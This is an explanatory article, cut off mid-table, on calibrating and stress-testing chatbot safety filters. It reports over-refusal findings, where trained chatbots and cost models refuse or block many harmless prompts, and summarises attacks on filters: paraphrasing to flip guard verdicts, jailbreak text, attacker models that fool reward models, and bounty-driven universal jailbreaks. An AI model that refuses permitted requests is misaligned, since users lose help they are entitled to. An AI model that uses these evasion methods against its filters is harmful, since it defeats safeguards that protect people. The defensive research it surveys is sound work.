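Real data may not follow a logistic curve. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes isotonic regression, which assumes only that the probability of harm never increases as the score rises. If 30% of the responses scoring 0 were unsafe, and 34% of an equal number scoring 0.5, isotonic regression would assign both groups a probability of 32%. Because it is more flexible than Platt scaling, it usually needs more labelled responses.

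Temperature scaling is the usual method for classifiers. It divides the log-odds of "unsafe" by a constant T. A probability of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, so with T = 3 it becomes sigmoid(1.53), or 82%. A probability of 50% stays at 50%, so no verdict changes. Temperature scaling isn't enough for a preference score, because it always turns a score of zero into 50%, and zero has no particular meaning on a plain preference model's scale. Platt scaling can change which score maps to 50% by adjusting b.

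These methods can work very well under favourable conditions. Hu fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose models on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The models were so overconfident that the fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9 reduces a confidence of 99% to 62%.

None of these calibration methods reverses the order of two responses, though isotonic regression can create ties. They therefore can't raise recall at a given false-positive rate. A developer who chooses a threshold by measuring both rates on labelled traffic gains nothing from calibration. Calibration helps when the system uses the probability itself, for instance to set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, or to multiply two probabilities as in Sparrow's reranking formula.

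Human review also depends on how confidence ranks the items. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if for a human reviewer, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, despite its lower ECE, because it was often confident when it was wrong. Fitting a temperature would not have changed either result.

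### Why one curve can't remove prompt offsets

Suppose the 100 responses that scored −1 in the example came from two kinds of prompt, 50 about chemistry and 50 about household chores. The preference model scores answers about chemistry too high, so 40 of the 50 chemistry responses are unsafe, compared with 10 of the 50 household ones. The fitted curve gives all 100 a 50% chance of being unsafe, which is 30 percentage points too low for the chemistry responses and 30 too high for the household ones.

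The overall ECE doesn't reveal the problem. Exactly half of the responses given a 50% probability of harm are unsafe, so the gap in that bin is zero. Isotonic regression can't fix the problem, because any function of the score alone gives equal scores equal probabilities.

*InfAlign* (2024) provides some evidence that the scale varies between prompts. The researchers scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and compared each score with the response's rank among the 100. The relationship between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt. The paper calls a reward model calibrated if the score matches the rank, but a score calibrated in this sense is not a probability of harm, because a response can outrank 90% of the others and still be unsafe if all of them are unsafe.

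A developer could fit a separate curve for each topic, but every topic would need its own labelled responses, and offsets could still vary within a topic. Fitting the curve to the difference between a response's score and a refusal's score is more promising. This would also account for safe responses that score lower than a refusal.

### Why the fit fails when traffic changes

Half of the 300 labelled responses in the example were unsafe. In traffic where only 5% are unsafe, the same curve is badly wrong, even if unsafe and safe responses each keep the same spread of scores. The odds that a response is unsafe fall by a factor of 19:

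| Preference score | Fitted probability | Actual probability in new traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| −3 | 88% | 28% |
| −1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |

A provider that blocked every response with an estimated probability of harm above 80% would expect nearly nine in ten of the blocked responses at −3 to be unsafe, but fewer than three in ten would be. If the provider knows the new share of unsafe responses, it can correct the estimate by subtracting log(19), or 2.94, from b. Moderation classifiers need the same correction. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and the temperatures in *Safety-Flag* come from data that are half harmful. A filter that is well calibrated on such a benchmark will be poorly calibrated on ordinary traffic unless the provider adjusts for the different share of unsafe text.

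There is no such simple correction when the scores change. This can happen when a provider updates the language model, particularly if it trains the new version to score highly on the same preference model. Scores may then rise more than safety does, and the old curve will understate the risk. A classifier's calibration also depends on which chatbot it is checking. Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard on ten chatbots' responses to attack prompts and found that its ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%.

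They also fitted a temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all their other datasets. On responses, the average ECE fell for eight of the nine classifiers, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. For MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, it rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu's much larger gains came from fitting and testing on the same mixture of benchmarks. The two studies used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a provider should fit the temperature on recent responses from its own system and refit it after every update.

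Another method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data. The developer runs the classifier on a blank input and divides its later probabilities by the ones from that run. This is meant to remove a general bias towards one verdict, much as subtracting a refusal's score removes an offset. It reduced the average error on prompts for five of six classifiers, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

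WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe. If it gives a real prompt a 95% chance of being safe, dividing by the blank-prompt probabilities produces adjusted values of 0.95/0.995, or about 0.95, for "safe" and 0.05/0.005, or 10, for "unsafe". The verdict therefore flips to "unsafe", even though WildGuard was fairly sure that the prompt was harmless. On responses, the method hurt MD-Judge even more, increasing its average error from 11.4% to 33.3%.

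### When people disagree about the label

All these methods normally assume that each response has one correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this assumption fails when people genuinely disagree, and studies the problem using image and language datasets with dozens of human judgements per item. The same problem arises with safety labels. If six out of ten annotators call a response unsafe, the majority label is "unsafe" and a perfect prediction of that label would be 100%, which doesn't reflect the four who thought the response was safe.

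Annotators probably often disagree about whether a response is safe, as the crowdworkers for Safe RLHF did. A developer who wants the probability to reflect this disagreement should collect several labels for each response and fit the curve to the share of people who chose "unsafe". If the filter enforces a written policy, though, some of the disagreement comes from annotators misreading the rules, and it would be better to have trained reviewers settle the disputed cases before fitting the curve.

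## Safe responses that the filter blocks

Even a well-calibrated filter blocks some safe responses, and a developer needs to know why, because the right fix depends on the cause. A filter may react to a sensitive word, such as "choke" in a question about judo. A preference model may give a clumsy but harmless answer the same low score as a dangerous one, or it may have learned from its training data to score refusals above nearly all other responses. Sometimes the filter applies its policy correctly, but the policy is too strict for the service, as when a writing tool for novelists forbids any mention of smuggling.

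### How comparisons reward evasion

When Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the preferred response. Suppose a worker asks how to poison a neighbour, and the chatbot offers instructions and "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question." The worker picks the instructions, so training raises the confused reply's score. A clear refusal would have been better than either, but the pair doesn't contain one. Because the workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, words like "poison" appear mostly in prompts where the evasive response was the better one.

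In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happened by hand-sorting a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 preferred responses in the harmlessness data. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot failed, by misunderstanding, repeating the question, asking for more information or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful and were preferred because the alternative was worse. The researchers did the sorting themselves and labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but only extensive mislabelling could hide a large number of good refusals.

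A preference model trained on these data therefore gets many examples in which a confused reply wins and few from which it can learn that a thoughtful reply is better. This may partly explain why the ranked chatbots in Anthropic's red-teaming experiment tended to be evasive.

Chehbouni and colleagues also chose three older language models without extensive safety training and trained them on the comparisons. They used direct preference optimisation, which applies a pairwise loss to the language model's own probabilities instead of training a separate preference model. They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous (such as one about killing time at an airport) and 200 unsafe prompts.

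| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 26.0% | 62.5% |

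The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they counted some confused replies as refusals. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on all the data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

This experiment tested small language models, not filters, but training a preference model on the same pairs would also push it towards favouring evasion. If the developer uses the model to rank drafts, it will tend to pick the evasive one. If the developer compares each response's score with that of a standard refusal, an inflated score for the refusal will push good answers below the threshold.

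### Too few examples of bad refusals

OpenAI had the same problem with data it had collected much more carefully. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), experienced annotators followed detailed guidelines to rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The first chatbot trained with these ratings refused every harmless prompt in the test. This happened because only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data came with a refusal that annotators had rated poorly, so examples of good refusals outnumbered examples of bad ones by three to one.

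Suppose each example compares a refusal with an answer, and a Bradley-Terry model ignores the prompt. It would fit the data best by scoring refusals log(3), or about 1.1, above answers, so it would predict a 75% probability that people prefer the refusal, whatever the request. OpenAI's reward model took some account of the prompt, but it still scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. The unbalanced safety data that caused this were only about 1% of the model's comparisons. A system that ranked drafts with this model would probably have shown users many needless refusals.

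To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to every harmless prompt with a stock refusal, so that the training data for each of these prompts included a refusal ranked below another response.

Mu and colleagues also proposed using rules in place of the human safety data. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it refuses, whether it complies and whether it is judgmental. The reward is

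total reward = r + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Here r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each p is the probability of a "yes". The researchers fitted the weights w so that responses the rules rank higher get higher totals. Refusing a harmless request lowers the total directly, no matter how many bad refusals the annotators saw.

Members of the team then judged three chatbots' responses without knowing which chatbot had written which:

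| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it. The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards had the highest F1, but the chatbot with no safety training also beat the one trained on human feedback, so a chatbot can get a high F1 on this test without being very safe. On a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found no unsafe content in 69% of responses from the chatbot without safety training, 96.0% with rule-based rewards and 99.8% with human feedback. Human feedback produced the safest chatbot, and rule-based rewards had a higher F1 only because they led to fewer false refusals.

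These results describe trained chatbots, so they don't show how well the rules would work as a run-time filter. A filter would have to answer more than a dozen questions about every response. The largest language model answered them correctly 94% of the time, but one that took about 0.5% as much computation to train was right only 75% of the time. Small models have improved a lot since 2024, so a filter that uses one may be more practical now.

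### Poor answers and alarming words

The rules separate bad responses from dangerous ones. They put nonsensical replies and replies with forbidden content into different classes, so a developer could block only the latter. An ordinary preference score doesn't distinguish between low quality and danger. To find out how much this matters, a developer can take answers that people have judged safe, make them vaguer, shorter or ruder, and count how many more the filter blocks.

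A similar test can show whether sensitive words trigger refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. After training on all of Anthropic's data, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Only the identity term changed, so the rest of the wording can't explain the gap.

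The likely cause is where the terms appear in the training data. "Young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness conversations, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness ones. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23%. Its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, so part of the change may be a weaker tendency to refuse any prompt.

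An overall false-positive rate can hide this kind of error. Suppose 2% of a service's traffic mentions a group that the filter associates with harm. If the filter blocks 60% of safe responses in that traffic and 0.8% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is only about 2%.

### A cost model that flagged nine in ten safe responses

Training on safe and unsafe labels should reduce such errors, but one test of Safe RLHF's cost model found an extremely high number of them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* ran the cost model on 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's own test data. It compared the results with those of its own classifier, which the researchers trained for this test on Safe RLHF's training data.

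| | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 534 of 534 | 422 of 466 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF*'s classifier | 526 of 534 | 22 of 466 |

The cost model blocks 91% of safe responses, while the classifier blocks 5%. The cost model's false-positive rate is too high for any provider to use it as a filter.

However, the paper proposed the classifier as a replacement for the cost model, and its result is very far from the one Dai and colleagues reported. A cost model with the 85.8% accuracy of their unified model would make 142 errors in 1,000 responses, so it could flag at most 142 safe ones. A stricter definition of harm can't explain the difference, because this test used the dataset's own labels.

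A misplaced threshold might explain much of the overblocking. Safe RLHF puts the boundary at a cost of zero, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports costs on a scale from 0 to 1, and a mistake in converting them could have moved the boundary. The counts are consistent with this, since all 44 responses that the cost model passed were safe. The chance of that would be less than one in a trillion if it had picked them at random. The scores therefore contained information about safety, and a higher threshold might have passed many more safe responses while still blocking most unsafe ones.

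But the paper's examples suggest that the threshold isn't the only problem. The cost model gave 0.59 to a list of ways to kill time at an airport, which a slightly higher threshold would pass. It gave 0.985 to a plain refusal to suggest a place to commit a murder, but only 0.839 to an answer that the researchers had labelled unsafe, about smuggling information past surveillance in a dystopian story. No threshold can pass the refusal and block the smuggling answer. The refusal's score seems to reflect the question about murder more than the reply. The researchers chose these examples to make their case, so they don't show how common the problem is.

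The cost model also did poorly in another of the paper's tests, where it blocked far more responses than the classifier but those it passed were hardly any safer. Safe RLHF's chatbot responded to 1,000 prompts. The cost model passed only 94 of the responses, of which human reviewers judged 8 (8.5%) unsafe. The classifier passed 786, of which they judged 72 (9.2%) unsafe. This test is less neutral than the first, because the reviewers worked for the project and the paper's definition of harm ignores the user's intent. The classifier used here had also learned from labels based on that definition.

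The paper's XSTest results look even worse for the cost model, which scored 0.07 on responses from Safe RLHF's chatbot and 0.32 on responses from the paper's own chatbot. The classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96. The formula is

score = 0.7 × (correct on safe prompts / 250) + 0.3 × (correct on unsafe prompts / 200)

The cost model's 0.07 comes from 18 correct results on safe prompts and 14 on unsafe ones. "Correct" on an unsafe prompt probably means that the chatbot refused and the cost model rated the refusal as safe. If it meant flagging the prompt, a model that flags almost everything would have scored close to 200. If the first reading is right, flagging too much lowers both halves of the score, and the test adds little to the earlier counts. A high score also doesn't mean that a model agrees with people. On the same responses from Safe RLHF's chatbot, the classifier was credited with 187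 correct refusals of unsafe prompts, while human reviewers counted 179.

There is little independent evidence on how often cost models block safe responses. *BeaverTails* (2023), by a team that overlaps heavily with Safe RLHF's, reports a "distinct separation" between a cost model's scores for safe and unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used the released cost model to evaluate chatbots on Safe RLHF's data. Its researchers did not use the model on another dataset because they thought it might be inaccurate there. Neither paper counts false refusals. The 91% figure is probably not typical of cost models, but a developer who downloads one should measure its false-positive rate before relying on zero as the threshold.

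### A policy that is too strict

An answer about a dystopian story suggested secret codes, messages hidden in art and private networks. The classifier in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gave it a 0.994 probability of being unsafe, and classifying it as unsafe is correct under the paper's definition of harm. A company that sells writing software would probably consider blocking the answer a false refusal.

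More training on the same labels won't fix this. Raising the threshold enough to pass a response with a score of 0.994 would also let through dangerous responses with lower scores. The developer has to change the policy. If the filter is a guard model that reads its policy at run time, the developer may only need to add a sentence that permits such content in fiction. With an ordinary preference model, the developer has to collect new comparisons and retrain.

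Before counting false refusals, a developer should have people label the test responses under the policy that the service will use. Otherwise, the count will include disagreements about the rules as well as the filter's mistakes.

### Classifiers on prompts that sound dangerous

Jiang and colleagues compared their reward model, CSRM, with several classifiers on XSTest and on OR-Bench, a similar benchmark for needless refusals. Both benchmarks contain only prompts, but CSRM judges responses, so the researchers gave each model an invented response, "Sure." followed by the prompt itself, and a policy that classified complying with harmful prompts as unsafe.

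| F1 | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| CSRM | 94.1% | 83.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 91.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.6% | 78.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 83.1% | 64.4% |

F1 doesn't give the false-positive rate, but it does limit it. If the researchers used all of XSTest and treated the unsafe prompts as the ones to catch, the number of safe prompts flagged can be at most

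400 × (1 / F1 − 1)

This is 25 of the 250 safe prompts (10%) for CSRM and 78 (31%) for Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 would also have the same F1 if it had flagged no safe prompts and missed 56 of the 200 unsafe ones.

CSRM's results show that a model trained partly on comparisons doesn't have to flag everything that sounds alarming. But CSRM was also trained on more than 600,000 labelled examples, so the comparisons may have contributed little to this result. The test also doesn't include real answers, which are what an output filter most needs to judge. A model could do well on "Sure." followed by a question about judo and still block a careful explanation of a judo choke.

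### Moving the threshold

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports false refusals directly. Jev is a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement a developer specifies. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used it mainly to filter prompts before they reached a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested it on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and on 720 harmful prompts from XSTest and another benchmark, AdvBench.

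| Filter | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3 (1.2%) | 527 (73.2%) |
| Blocks prompts scoring 0.50 or more | 27 (10.8%) | 17 (2.4%) |
| Blocks prompts scoring 0.765 or more | 10 (4.0%) | 33 (4.6%) |
| Reviews responses to borderline prompts | 10 (4.0%) | 40 (5.6%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 let the language model answer 17 more safe prompts and 16 more harmful ones. An answer to a harmful prompt can still be safe. One of the researchers checked 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe.

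In the last row, the system blocked prompts that scored 0.90 or more and answered those below 0.30 without further checks. For prompts in between, the language model wrote a response and Jev reviewed it. This did slightly worse than using the higher threshold alone. Jev reviewed 79 responses and blocked 13, of which 6 were safe. It blocked 14% of the responses to safe prompts and 19% of those to harmful ones, so the review barely distinguished between them. One reason may be that Jev received the response without the prompt. For instance, it blocked an answer about choking an opponent in judo, which a filter that also received the question might have passed.

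Cognetti and Krishnamachari also chose a threshold using 60% of the prompts, aiming to refuse no more than 10% of the safe ones, and tested it on the rest. In the test group, the filter refused 14.0% of the safe prompts. There were only about 100 of these, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points and the excess over 10% could easily be chance. A provider with a firm limit on false refusals should use many more safe examples and aim somewhat below the limit.

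### What each error costs

XSTest's safe prompts are meant to be confusing, so a filter should wrongly block a much smaller share of ordinary responses. But even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones, because most ordinary responses are safe. Suppose a system writes 100,000 responses, of which 0.5% are unsafe, and the filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It correctly blocks 450 of the 500 unsafe responses and wrongly blocks 1,990 of the 99,500 safe ones, so more than four in five blocks are mistakes. The developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.45% to make the number of wrong blocks equal the number of correct ones.

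How much harm these mistakes do depends on how the system handles the 2,440 flagged responses. It could refuse the request, write a second draft and refuse only if the filter flags that too, or send the response to a reviewer. Assume that the filter flags half of the second drafts for harmless requests, since the same topic is likely to trigger it again. Assume also that the requests behind the 450 caught responses produce only unsafe drafts, that the filter misses 10% of these, and that the reviewer is right nine times in ten.

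| Action on a flagged response | Safe requests refused | Unsafe responses shown | Extra work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 1,990 | 50 | None |
| Write one more draft | 995 | 95 | 2,440 drafts |
| Send to a reviewer | 199 | 95 | 2,440 reviews |

If a false refusal does 1 unit of harm and showing an unsafe response does k units, refusing does 1,990 + 50k units in total. Running no filter would do 500k, so this filter is worth having only if k is greater than about 4.4. Writing another draft does 995 + 95k, which is less than refusing if k is below about 22. Sending responses to a reviewer is better than refusing if k is below about 40, before counting the reviewer's time. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 122 hours, and users would have to wait for their answers. A slower, more accurate model could review each response in seconds, but it might make some of the same mistakes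 as the filter.

The value of k varies with the type of harm. Showing a mild insult may be no worse than refusing a reasonable question, while showing instructions for a weapon could be thousands of times worse. A provider can therefore refuse immediately when the filter flags possible weapon instructions, and generate another draft when it flags possible rudeness. This is easy with a moderation classifier that identifies the broken rule, but not with a preference score alone, which doesn't show why a response scored low.

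False refusals also vary in how much harm they do. If the blocked response was itself a refusal, like the reply to the murder question, the user just gets a different refusal and loses very little. But replacing a supportive reply with a stock refusal could seriously harm a user who has mentioned suicide.

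## How each kind of filter holds up under attack

A user who wants harmful text will look for unsafe responses that a filter misses. If the filter misses 1% of them and the user makes 100 independent attempts that each produce an unsafe response, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who finds wording that works can use it again.

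A robust filter should give the same verdict when the wording of a response changes but its meaning doesn't. It should stay accurate in languages and formats that were rare in its training data. It should also stop unsafe text when someone is trying to bypass it. A filter that changes its verdict because of a typo probably won't withstand a determined attacker, who may also get past filters that handle typos well.

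### Rewording and preference models

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models by altering the prompts and responses in RewardBench. They made 28 kinds of change, such as paraphrasing the text, putting it in quotation marks or adding typos. For safety prompts, they also added known jailbreak text, which is meant to make a language model ignore its safety training. Most changes affected both responses in a pair equally, so a robust model should still have preferred the same one.

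All ten models became less accurate, and some changes made them do worse than random guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solutions always present the final answer in one format and the wrong solutions in another. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so it had evidently learned to rely partly on the format. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) cites similar findings from another benchmark, RM-Bench, and from research on reward models' sensitivity to length and style.

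Ranking tests may understate the problem for a filter with a fixed threshold. Wu and colleagues found that some changes barely affected the ranking but drastically altered the scores. The user writes the prompt, so an attacker could look for wording that creates a large prompt offset and lifts a harmful response above the threshold. Measuring a response's score relative to a refusal's would prevent this only if the wording raised both scores equally.

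To make a reward model more stable, the researchers paraphrased each training response and penalised any difference between the scores of the two versions:

loss = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

If a response has a rating of 3 and a score of 3.2, and its paraphrase has a score of 2.2, the loss is 0.04 + 10 = 10.04. Nearly all of it comes from the inconsistency. The results on safety pairs were mixed:

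| Training method | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | Drop on paraphrases alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Paraphrases as extra data | 79.8% | 72.6% | 2.4 points |
| Penalty for inconsistent scores | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 points |

In the safety category, the penalty made the model more stable but less accurate, even on the altered pairs. It improved accuracy on altered pairs in the other three categories, which cover chat and reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety was the exception because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

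### Rewording and moderation classifiers

Moderation classifiers also react to wording. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. They used a small language model to paraphrase responses and to check that the meaning stayed the same. In one example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% chance of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. A filter with a threshold of 50% would pass the first refusal and block the second.

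Paraphrasing a response changed guard models' "unsafe" verdicts much more often than their "safe" verdicts. When a guard model gave the original response at most a 25% chance of being safe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict to "safe" in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. When it gave at least a 75% chance, a paraphrase changed the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases.

The figures for unsafe responses are rough. For three of the models they are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that very few responses fell into this group. The language model that checked the paraphrases was also unreliable. Of the pairs it accepted on a standard test of sentence similarity, people had rated only 64% as very similar, though this rose to 92% when the researchers required near-certainty. Some verdicts may therefore have been right to change, because the paraphrase had changed the meaning.

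To reduce the instability, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard model to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Training towards the average score made the models rate nearly everything as safer, which reduced their accuracy. The researchers instead used a lower target when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest. For instance, if five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.3, but their method uses the 25th percentile, which is 0.1.

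This made all six models more stable. The average share of responses whose verdict changed fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three points for five of the models and barely changed for the sixth.

The researchers also tried styles that the models hadn't seen in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. "Unsafe" verdicts again became more stable for all six models, but "safe" verdicts became less stable for three. For the larger Granite Guardian, the share of "safe" verdicts that a paraphrase could change rose from 19% to 27%. A provider that uses this method should therefore check whether it causes more false refusals.

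### Unfamiliar languages

*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 914 safety pairs in ten languages. Each pair contains a refusal and an unsafe answer to the same unsafe prompt, with the prompt and unsafe answer translated from WildGuard's test set. Random guessing would pick the refusal half the time.

| Reward model | Refusal preferred |
|---|---:|
| Skywork-Reward | 81.7% |
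| URM | 64.1% |
| Tulu 2.5 | 40.4% |
| OffsetBias | 25.3% |
| FsfairX | 14.4% |

Three of the five models usually preferred the unsafe answer. FsfairX preferred it about six times in seven, although it picked the correct solution to mathematics problems 78% of the time. Random errors can't explain a score so far below chance. FsfairX may have learned that people generally prefer an answer to a refusal. Son and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because the original prompts were designed to be adversarial. The refusals were more fluent than the machine-translated unsafe answers, which should have made the test easier.

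Accuracy on the safety pairs was also 18.4% lower in languages with little text online than in English, averaged over all 12 models tested, including general-purpose language models acting as judges. The test didn't include any guard models, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

In another test, Son and colleagues had the models score the same good and bad reading-comprehension exercises in 122 languages. In languages with less text online, good exercises tended to score lower and bad ones higher. If safety scores shift the same way, a threshold chosen in English would block more safe responses and pass more unsafe ones in these languages.

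The researchers summarised the differences in an index:

consistency index = average over languages of (score gap in that language / largest score gap in any language)

The score gap is the average score of the good exercises minus that of the bad ones. If the gap is 4 in English and 2 in Swahili, the index is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The open models struggled to exceed 0.6. But even a perfect index of 1 wouldn't show that one threshold works in every language, because adding the same amount to every score in a language doesn't change its gap.

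### Training preference models on adversarial examples

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to attack three leading reward models. They rewarded it for writing responses that the target model scored above average but a different reward model scored very low. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the response to one that human judges thought was better.

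By this measure, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. Replacing words with synonyms, an older method of attack, succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time. The human judges rated only 50 examples for each method, and ratings from language models sometimes differed sharply from theirs. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one language model's ratings gave a success rate of 71% and another's gave 24%.

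Bukharin and colleagues then attacked smaller reward models of their own and added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data. They paired each attack, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response as the preferred one, so people didn't need to label anything. After two rounds of attacking and retraining, they could no longer find successful attacks with the same method. They could also train a chatbot with the more robust reward model for two to three times as many steps before its quality declined. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

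This is good evidence that adversarial pairs can make a preference model more robust, but only against the kind of attack used in training. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The tests measured the quality of responses, not whether they were harmful. On RewardBench's safety pairs, accuracy was 85.4% before adversarial training and 85.1% after it.

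Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. A provider that uses a publicly available preference model as a filter therefore takes an extra risk, since attackers can practise on an exact copy. The same is true of open guard models.

### Training classifiers on adversarial prompts

WildGuard provides older but clearer evidence that adversarial training data helps a classifier. When Rao and colleagues retrained it without their synthetic adversarial examples, which included harmful and harmless prompts, its F1 on adversarial prompts fell from 85.5% to 77.1%.

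The drop evidently had more to do with the kind of data removed than with the amount. It followed the removal of about 40,000 items, nearly half of the training data. Removing the ordinary synthetic examples instead, about 31,500 items, gave an F1 of 85.7% on adversarial prompts.

The effect on *responses* to adversarial prompts was much smaller, with F1 falling only from 68.4% to 67.8% without the adversarial examples. An attack usually disguises the prompt, but the answer may still be recognisably harmful, so an output filter may benefit less from this kind of training. WildGuard was also much less accurate on these responses than on the prompts, so it had more room to improve on them.

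Rao and colleagues also used WildGuard to filter both prompts and responses for Tulu 2, an open chatbot. The share of 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of 250 harmless ones rose from zero to one. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, 53.1% of the attacks still succeeded. However, the test prompts came from the same method that the researchers had used to produce WildGuard's adversarial training data, so they resembled that data more than a new attacker's prompts would.

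### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented classifiers built to resist attack come from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and responses on both kinds of topic. The researchers then varied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses as the protected model wrote them.

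Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype that blocked information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

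But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to deploy. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. In automated tests with new attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to below 5%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%. It also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of difficult chemistry questions. The paper's best-known results therefore come from two different systems. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on the prototype, but the low refusal rate was measured on the later version, which was tested automatically.

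In several experiments, more training examples and more kinds of variation each improved the classifiers' recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Adding synthetic examples of *permitted* topics improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking too much. However, the researchers left automatically generated attacks out of the later version's training data because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to forbidden topics.

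*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that attackers had found ways around the older design. The paper compared that design with three newer ones, using eight target questions. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Serious attacks | Queries by attackers | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative compute |
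|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
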